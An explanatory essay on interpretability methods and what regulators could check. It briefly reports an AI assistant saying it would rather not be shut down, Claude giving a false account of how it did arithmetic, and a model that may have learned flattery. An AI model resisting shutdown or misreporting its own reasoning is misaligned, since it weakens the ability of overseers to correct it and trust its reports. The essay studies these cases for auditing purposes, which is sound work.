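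The researchers choose how much each term counts. If minimality counts too little, several pieces share one function. If it counts too much, the estimates for necessary pieces fall below 1 and the outputs get worse.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), from largely the same team, introduced an earlier method with similar aims, called attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each component was as large as the whole network, so a hundred components took a hundred times the network's memory. The method used derivatives to choose the components for each input, and researchers had to specify in advance how many each input needed. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, it found the right components only within a very narrow range of settings.

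### Toy networks with known answers

The team tested the newer method on networks small enough that the right answer could be worked out beforehand. One network compresses five inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs the five. Each column of its weight matrix matters only when the corresponding input is present, so the right answer is one piece per column. The team allowed 20 pieces, and the method used five. These five pieces pointed in the same directions as the columns, and their lengths were within about 1 percent of the columns' lengths. The older method's pieces were about 10 percent too short.

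The answer was less clear for a network that computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. The new method split the neurons' input matrix into 100 pieces, one for each function, and their output matrix into 50 pieces that always act together, in effect a single component. The older method had split the output matrix into 100 components, roughly one per function. The team had not been sure what to expect for that matrix, and now believes the older result was wrong. The older list looked just as orderly, so someone who had seen only that list would have had little reason to doubt it.

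In deeper toy networks, the results also depended on the random starting point.

### A language model with 67 million weights

Splitting a language model into pieces requires a better way to estimate which pieces are necessary. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". A helper network that processes one piece and one word at a time might have to give both uses of "bank" the same score, although the second is probably more important for predicting what follows "manager".

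*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, therefore uses one large helper network that takes the activations for the whole text as input. The team trained a four-layer language model with 67 million weights and split 24 of its matrices, which hold about 28 million of those weights, into components.

Removing pieces at random was too weak a test at this scale. A program that searched for the most damaging combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces to remove could make the predictions worse than random ones. The team added such a program to the training, so that the predictions had to hold up under the removals it found. They also penalized pieces that were needed very often, because some pieces were serving two unrelated functions.

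The method used 9,972 of the 38,912 pieces available. On average, the model needs 205 of those 9,972 at each position in a text, or about 2 percent. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different pieces switched on. The perplexities are converted from the team's figures, and the last column shows how much of the original training would produce an equally good model.

| Pieces switched on | Perplexity | Equivalent share of training |
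|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.0 | 100% |
| All pieces | 15.2 | 82% |
| Necessary pieces, with the others shrunk at random | 17.1 | 27% |
| Necessary pieces only | 18.9 | 12% |

Together, the components reproduce the model well. But a description of how the model handles a particular text would cover only the components needed for that text, and with those alone the model predicts no better than it did after 12 percent of its training. The description would therefore leave out most of what the model learned after that point.

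The pieces also fail under a longer attack. The team measured how far the predictions moved from the original ones using KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing has changed. It was 0.8 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, but 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that nobody should demand complete robustness, because a determined search can add up tiny effects from thousands of practically idle pieces. They admit they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

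### Ten thousand labels

Each of the 9,972 pieces in use consists of between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers. Written out in full, they come to between 15 and 38 million numbers, which is comparable to the model's 28 million weights, so the description is short only because it uses labels in place of the numbers.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a label of about eight words for each of 10,000 pieces, based on up to 30 passages in which the piece was necessary and statistics on the words involved. Together, the labels are about as long as a novel. One piece, for example, responds to "and", "or" and "but", and another to the introductions and titles of texts, especially scientific papers.

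Some labels are wrong. Two pieces mostly respond to the words just after the start of a text, whatever those words are, but their labels don't reflect this. The team also had a language model pick out the passage that didn't belong in a group. The pieces did about as well on this test as competing methods based on activations, once the team ignored very low estimates of necessity. The test shows that the passages have something in common, but not that the label describes it correctly.

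Changing a piece is a stronger test of its label. Several pieces respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley. The team altered one of them to push the model towards the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had the same effect and disturbed other text less, and the team says it picked an easy case. Still, the team predicted the model's behaviour from a description of part of its weights, which nobody could do with a super weight.

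### A short explanation that leaves out the cause

The team's study of brackets shows how a disclosure could mislead. After an opening angle bracket and "u , v", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.55. The researchers found 14 pieces that make this prediction correctly when everything else is switched off. But those 14 fail completely when the attacking program can switch other pieces partly back on. For the similar prediction one word earlier, an explanation that withstood the attacks needed 162 pieces.

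Much of the difference comes from parts that look dispensable under the easier test. When the team removed a handful of attention pieces in the second layer from the real model, the probability of the closing bracket fell from 0.55 to 0.015. With all the supposedly unnecessary pieces switched off, removing the same attention pieces left the probability at almost 1. A developer could publish the list of 14 and show that it works, even though it leaves out much of the actual cause.

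### Repeated runs find different pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues split the same model's weights into pieces five times, changing only the random seed. They matched each piece with the most similar one from another run and measured the similarity on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The average was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for random pieces, so the runs overlap somewhat, but most pieces have no close counterpart. Grouping pieces that act together into larger components raised the average only to 0.32. Some activation-based methods reached 0.6 to 0.8 with their usual training.

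The number of pieces the method uses is much more stable. When the team varied the number available from half to four times the original, the method always used 6,500 to 7,000. This count was made slightly differently from the one that gave 9,972.

This instability is worse than the one Razavi and colleagues warned about, where the same function ends up in different neurons after a network is retrained, because here only the analysis changes. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be many equally good sets of pieces. If so, a company could run the analysis several times and publish the set with the least embarrassing labels.

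Narrower questions about a model may have more stable answers. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey look only for the components that handle chosen inputs and leave everything else in one large remainder. They report reproducible results on small language models. For example, an official who wanted to know how a model treats applicants' addresses would not need to find the components that predict closing brackets.

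The targeted method also saves computation. Decomposing the 67-million-weight model took about 13 billion tokens of text, a quarter of the amount used to train it, and a helper network wider than the model. The forum announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but Vigouroux and Sharkey, one of whom worked on both projects, call scaling it up costly and risky.

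### Models that are mostly zeros

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) avoided the search for components by training a simpler model from the start. They trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer and fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

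The researchers then looked for circuits. A circuit is the smallest part of a model that can do a particular task with every other part fixed at its average activation. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

One circuit uses only nine weights to determine whether quoted text should close with a single or a double quotation mark. An early neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which the model uses to produce the matching closing mark.

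Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested, and its description led to a testable prediction. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. This happened in the complete model, and very long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. Epidemiologists can similarly use CovidSim's latent period to predict what should happen in a case that nobody has simulated yet.

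Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the best ordinary ones. Explaining each circuit took a researcher about a day, and they chose three that looked simple.

A bank would therefore use an ordinary model, and an explanation of a sparse one would only describe a substitute for it. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model along with translators between its activations and an ordinary model's. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. Gao and colleagues call these results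 preliminary.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but doubts that the circuits show what the full models do. The search for a small circuit also succeeded on a nonsense task, so it can apparently assemble a circuit that the model never used. Parts can play a different role in the circuit than in the full model. Gao and colleagues did find that deleting a circuit from the full model badly damages the model's performance on the task. For the nested lists, the correct prediction about the full model is better evidence than the size of the circuit.

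### Descriptions that a computer can test

In sparse models, even some single weights have a role that can be described. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short programs to describe when each weight matters, for example "when the current word is *import* or *from*".

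The researchers tested each program by removing the weight, then restoring it only at the positions the program marked as important. Restoring it there had to undo at least 75 percent of the increase in error caused by the removal. For instance, if removing a weight raises the model's error by 0.0010, restoring it at the marked positions has to bring the increase down to 0.00025 or less. Restoring the weight at all the other positions instead could undo at most 25 percent of the increase. The researchers disqualified any program that marked more than half of all positions. They repeated the test on ten samples of text that the language model had not seen.

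| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, trained on code | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

The low figures for the two ordinary models support the earlier evidence that single weights are the wrong unit to describe in such models. Even in the best sparse model, 85 percent of the nonzero weights have no reliable description, although some may have a role too complicated for these short programs to capture. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the ranking of the four models.

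### What an official could check

These programs would suit a regulator better than the eight-word labels for Goodfire's pieces. An official doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the programs, because a computer can run them on new text and count the failures. A developer could write similar programs for rank-one pieces, which can be removed and restored in the same way.

An official with the weights and the published pieces could also add up the pieces and compare the sum with the original matrices, which is simple arithmetic. Checking which pieces are necessary takes more work, because the official would have to run the attacking program and decide how many steps the pieces must survive, and there is no agreed standard for this. The official could set the random seed or repeat the analysis to stop a company from choosing among several runs.

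Goodfire and OpenAI have published the code for these methods, and OpenAI has released the weights of its sparse models, so outsiders can already practise these checks. A company that keeps its commercial model's weights secret would have to let officials run the checks on its computers.

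## Tracing one answer through a model and back to its training data

A component's label describes what it does across many texts, but a loan applicant turned down by a language model wants to know why it gave one particular answer. Researchers have two ways to explain a single answer without naming any weight. An attribution graph traces the steps from the prompt to the answer. Training-data influence methods trace the answer back to the documents that made the model more likely to give it.

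### A substitute built from readable features

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe the attribution graphs that Anthropic developed for its Claude models. They did not build the graphs from the model's own neurons, because many neurons seemed to respond to a mixture of unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

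The team instead trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, made of features, which work much like neurons but are far more numerous. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and becomes active only if its pattern is strong enough there. An active feature adds to the substitute's output in that layer and all later ones. Training penalises any difference from the real MLPs' output, and also penalises active features so that only a few are active at a time. The largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for each token. The researchers label a feature by reading passages in which it is active and checking which tokens it makes more likely.

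On its own, the substitute is a rough copy. The best one for a small 18-layer research model matched the original's next-token prediction on 50 percent of the test prompts. These prompts were harder than ordinary text because the team used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence.

To explain a particular answer, the researchers therefore patch the substitute. They hold the attention patterns and the normalisation at the values the original model computed for that prompt. They also add back the difference wherever the features get an MLP's output wrong. These patches guarantee that the output matches the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the features reproduce the original's steps.

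### From features to a graph

With attention and normalisation fixed, what a feature receives is a plain sum:

input to a feature = sum over earlier features of (activation × connection)

An earlier feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of 1.5 contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3. Another with an activation of 4 and a connection of −0.5 contributes −2, so the total is 1. The prompt's words and the corrections contribute in the same way. Each contribution appears as an arrow in the graph.

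The numbers are this simple because the researchers have frozen most of the interactions. In the same way, the effect of interest rates in the earlier loan formula becomes a simple multiple once the applicant's savings are fixed. An attribution graph is therefore a local analysis, and each prompt needs its own graph.

A feature can also affect the answer through other features. To measure this, the team converts the sizes of the contributions to each feature into shares that add up to 1, multiplies the shares along each path and adds the products. Suppose feature X supplies 60 percent of the input to feature Y, Y supplies 50 percent of the input to the answer, and X also supplies 20 percent of the answer's input directly. X's influence is then 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.5.

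Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the features and arrows with the least influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and one arrow in 500. They then score the remaining graph from 0 to 1 by how much of the influence it accounts for. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes (features, words and outputs) scored 0.87, one with 55 nodes scored 0.70, and one with 27 scored 0.58. The researchers then merge similar features by hand. In another acronym prompt, for example, three features responded to "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered.

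### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The team's clearest example is the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes with 95. In the graph, one path computes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Other paths use the approximate size of the numbers and activate features for a sum of about 92. The last-digit path and the approximate-size paths both feed into features for sums ending in 95.

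*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a companion paper, reports that when the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Claude had not used that method, so a company that disclosed its explanation would have given a false account of how it reached the answer.

To check the graph, the team set the original model's features for a number ending in 6 to the opposite of their normal values. As the graph predicted, the whole last-digit path weakened while the features for a sum of about 92 stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. But when they did the same to the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but not what it would change to.

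Addition is unusually easy to study because the team could plot each feature's activation for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. When they labelled features from passages of text alone, they made many mistakes, such as taking the feature for the pair 6 and 9 to be one for any sum ending in 5. They suspect that labels for less clear-cut subjects, such as harmful requests, are worse.

The team also looked for connections that hold for every prompt, which would describe the model rather than one answer. Many of the strongest were meaningless because they linked features that are never active together. The connections became clear only when the researchers looked just at features active on addition problems. As with single weights, the size of a connection is not informative until someone knows how the model uses it.

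### How often a graph helps

According to the companion paper, the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter.

Broader tests gave mixed results. Across pairs of features, the influence of one feature on the other in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much the second changed when the team removed the first from the original model. When the team made the same change in the patched substitute and the original, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged increasingly in later layers. The interventions in the worked examples also make the method look somewhat better than it is. The researchers usually tried several ranges of layers and chose the one with the largest effect. They also kept the attention patterns fixed, as the graph does, so the interventions could not show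 what the graph misses by doing this.

That omission can make a graph useless. When asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Claude answered B. The graph traced this answer to a feature for text following the letter B, which doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as the right option. It did that through attention. A model that assesses loans may use attention similarly to find the decisive line in a bank statement.

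In another case, the team asked Claude for malicious code in a prompt with scrambled spelling, and Claude refused. Nearly all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were corrections, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. A graph also omits inactive features by default. Claude has features for being unable to answer, which familiar names suppress. To explain why Claude makes up an answer, a researcher has to know that these features should have been active. The team found them by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

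### Later work on attention

Researchers have since made some progress with attention. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) presents preliminary work on 129 questions with two possible answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku got all of them right, but only 48.1 percent when each question came with a statement that the user intended harm. The researchers found that features for harm and for refusal together reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 percent. Neuronpedia, a website where researchers publish features and graphs, also lists a version of circuit tracing with interpretable attention, by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University.

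Outsiders can make graphs for models whose weights are public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for this, and *Circuit-Tracer* reports tests on models with up to 14 billion weights. Training the substitute takes the most computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for a model with 2 billion weights and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion, where the substitute has more features and is trained on more text. Each graph then takes little computation, but people still need considerable time to interpret it.

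### Ordinary neurons as readable units

All of this would be simpler if the model's own neurons were readable. In early 2025 they did not seem to be, and Ameisen and colleagues found that learned features did substantially better than neurons on all their measures. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through ordinary neurons, with no trained substitute, and found them as sparse as circuits made from learned features. They also repeated, on Llama 3.1-8B, one of Anthropic's case studies, in which the model has to identify the state a city is in before naming that state's capital. Small groups of neurons handled the intermediate step.

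In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which produced the largest of the weight decompositions, and earlier helped introduce the idea of superposition. Because a neuron in a modern language model can have a positive or a negative activation, Cammarata assesses the two signs separately and calls them poles. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90 percent of poles have one main job and another 7 percent have two related jobs, while researchers do not yet understand 2 to 4 percent. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI rated about 1.7 percent of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

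Much of the difference depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call them unrelated. Another neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so how many jobs it has depends on how weak an activation the analyst counts. Counting each sign separately also raises the figure, since a neuron with a different job for each sign counts as two successes. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and warns against relying on a single score.

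In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), from the same company, report more formal tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. On each token, they set the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts to zero. This raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent.

They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text 95 percent of the time. Random text makes that test easy, but two others were harder. In one, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real values with the simulated ones repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. In the other, a model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly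 than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The eight-word labels in Goodfire's weight decomposition had not passed any comparable test.

### What a neuron adds

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the residual stream. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1-8B makes the token "John" more likely both for a question about password-cracking software (John the Ripper) and for one about the fourth Gospel (John the evangelist). The two questions seem unrelated if one looks only at what activates the neuron.

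Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. This doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90 percent, because they counted individual contributions and Cammarata counted poles. The John neuron could pass their test even if an auditor who looked only at its inputs concluded that it had two functions.

They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact. Each entry on a list of these neurons might therefore be understandable, but the list would be long.

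### How many neurons one token needs

The length of such lists is the main objection in inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a forum post about 23 open models. The researchers measured how many neurons each model has to keep on each token if its prediction error may rise by no more than 2.9 percent, the figure from the Goodfire study. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

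| Model family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's figure also looks less impressive when the count includes an expert that is active for every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. The model then keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons instead of 7.8 percent.

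The objection is strong against a complete account of what a model computes. It matters less for a single answer, because most of those 286,000 neurons may have nothing to do with the part a reader wants explained. On a test of subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues needed only about a hundred neurons to control the model's choice.

Both sides may be partly right. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that models pack extra concepts into the residual stream, where space is short, but not into the neurons, where the overlap would cause too much noise. Part of the evidence is that in Goodfire's weight decomposition, the MLPs used fewer pieces than they have neurons. testingthewaters (2026) adds in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether these results apply to those companies'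 unpublished designs.

### What readable neurons would change

Neurons are more practical to name in a disclosure than the pieces of a weight decomposition, which differ from run to run. Neurons are in the model file, so an official and a company who both refer to neuron 2760 in layer 28 mean the same thing. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the neurons either, although retraining the model would produce different ones.

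In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had hidden. They also examined models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the forgetting methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

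None of this would make it worth demanding a complete list of a model's parts. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models towards nearer-term safety work, such as finding the causes of particular incidents. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A regulator who asks why a model gave one harmful answer is asking for the kind of work these teams now do.

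### From an answer to the training documents

An attribution graph can show that a feature for short employment contributed to a refusal, but not why the model connects short employment with refusing. Finding out why requires looking at the training data. One test is to remove a document, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes. Repeating this for millions of documents is impractical, so researchers estimate the result with an influence function, a method from statistics that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017.

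The calculation starts from the fact that, at the end of ideal training, the documents' pulls on the weights balance. Suppose one document now counts slightly more, by an amount ε. It pulls the weights in its own direction until the other documents pull back equally hard. How far the weights move depends on the curvature, which measures how quickly the total error rises in each direction. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, the same pull moves the weights a hundred times as far in the second. With d for the gradient of the document's error, H for the table of curvatures and g for the gradient of the answer's log-probability, the weights move by −εH⁻¹d. The answer's log-probability therefore changes by ε times

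influence = −gᵀH⁻¹d

Each gradient has one entry for every weight, so the calculation uses every weight. It produces a single number for each document.

A model with one weight shows how this works. It predicts the same repayment time for every loan and was trained on three loans that took 1, 2 and 6 years to repay. If the error is half the squared difference between the predicted and actual times, training sets the weight to the average, 3. The curvature is 1, the gradient of the error for the six-year loan is 3 − 6 = −3, and the gradient of the prediction is 1, so that loan's influence is 3. Each loan is a third of the data, so removing the six-year loan means ε = −1/3, and the prediction should change by about −1/3 × 3 = −1, from 3 years to 2. Retraining on the other two loans gives 1.5. The estimate is poor because removing one loan in three is not a small change. With 1,000 loans, the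 estimated change would be within about 0.1 percent of the true change.

Unlike a ranking of weights, the exact score does not depend on how an engineer writes the model. Suppose the file stores the weight divided by ten. Both gradients become ten times as large and the curvature a hundred times as large. These changes cancel (10 × 10 / 100 = 1), so the influence is still 3. In a real network, some directions, like the sloppy combinations of weights, have almost no curvature, and dividing by a number that close to zero would give very large scores. Researchers therefore add a small constant to the curvature, which makes the score depend somewhat on the scale of the weights.

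### Influence in large language models

A model with 52 billion weights has a curvature table with about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic approximated this table by treating each layer separately and building each layer's table from much smaller ones. They could then score training documents by their influence on an answer, for models up to this size. Because every document needs its own gradient, they often searched only documents that shared words with the question.

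An AI assistant answered that it would rather not be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training documents mainly shared phrases with the answer. For the largest model, they shared the answer's theme, and many were about machines with human-like feelings or a wish to survive. The influence was spread over many documents, which suggests that the model was not simply copying one of them.

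This was an important result in 2023, but later methods search more widely. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang and colleagues (2024) scored all the documents in a collection of more than 160 billion tokens for their influence on a model with 8 billion weights. They found that the documents with the most influence on a factual answer often did not state the fact, and that an ordinary keyword search was better at finding documents that did. A company that listed the documents most similar to an answer would therefore not show where the answer came from.

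### Retraining as the test

Grosse and colleagues could not retrain a 52-billion-weight model to check their scores. Smaller models allow a direct test, which Park and colleagues (2023) introduced with their method TRAK. The researchers train new models on many random subsets of the training data, each perhaps half of the full set. For each subset, they add up the influence scores of its documents to predict how the new model will answer. They then compare the predicted ranking of the models with the actual ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means the scores put all the models in the right order.

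Influence functions often do poorly on this test for neural networks. One reason is that the formula assumes training continues until the pulls balance, and developers usually stop before then. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids this assumption. Its method follows the training run backwards, step by step, and calculates how the final answer would have changed if each example had counted slightly more. On image classifiers and small language models, its predictions came close to the results of retraining, while the predictions of earlier methods often correlated only weakly with those results.

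To achieve this accuracy, the computer has to work back through the entire training run for each answer it explains, using the same order of examples and the same random numbers. This is feasible for a short fine-tuning run but not for the months of training that produce a leading model. The scores are also most accurate for small changes to the training data. If a thousand documents make the same claim, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each gets a low score even though the model would answer differently if all of them were removed. Grouping the documents helps, as it does with repeated facts in a prompt.

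### What an outsider could check

The two methods answer different questions and need different access:

| | Attribution graph | Training-data influence |
|---|---|---|
| Explains | How the model got from this prompt to this answer | Which documents made the answer more likely |
| Unit a reader sees | Labelled features or neurons | Documents |
| Best test | Change a feature and compare the answer with the prediction | Remove documents and retrain |
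| Access needed | Weights | Weights, training data and, for the most accurate method, a record of the training run |
| Main cost | Training the substitute, then hours of interpretation | A gradient for every document, or a replay of training for every answer |

Documents have an advantage over features because nobody has to label them. A bank's customer who learns that the model learned how to treat short employment from loan files of the 2009 recession can object that conditions have changed. She couldn't object to a feature in this way unless she trusted its label. But the files may contain other customers' personal data, and a company may consider its training data its most valuable secret. As with the trade secrets in CK's case, an authority or court could examine the documents on the customer's behalf.

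The files could also mislead an official. A company could leave embarrassing documents out of the collection it searches, and every remaining score might still be correct. The official would need the complete collection, or at least a way to confirm that the model was trained on it. When making a graph, the company could choose a prompt for which graphs work well, or merge features under a harmless label. The official can guard against this by choosing the prompts and naming the interventions in advance.

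The most practical check may be on fine-tuning, which uses far less data than the rest of training. In the earlier example of a model that may have learned flattery from human preferences, the developer could score the preference examples by their influence on a set of flattering answers, then repeat the fine-tuning without the top 1 percent. For comparison, the developer could run it once more with the same number of examples removed at random. If the model stopped flattering people only when the top-scoring examples were removed, the official would know that those examples mattered and could read them without examining the model's weights.
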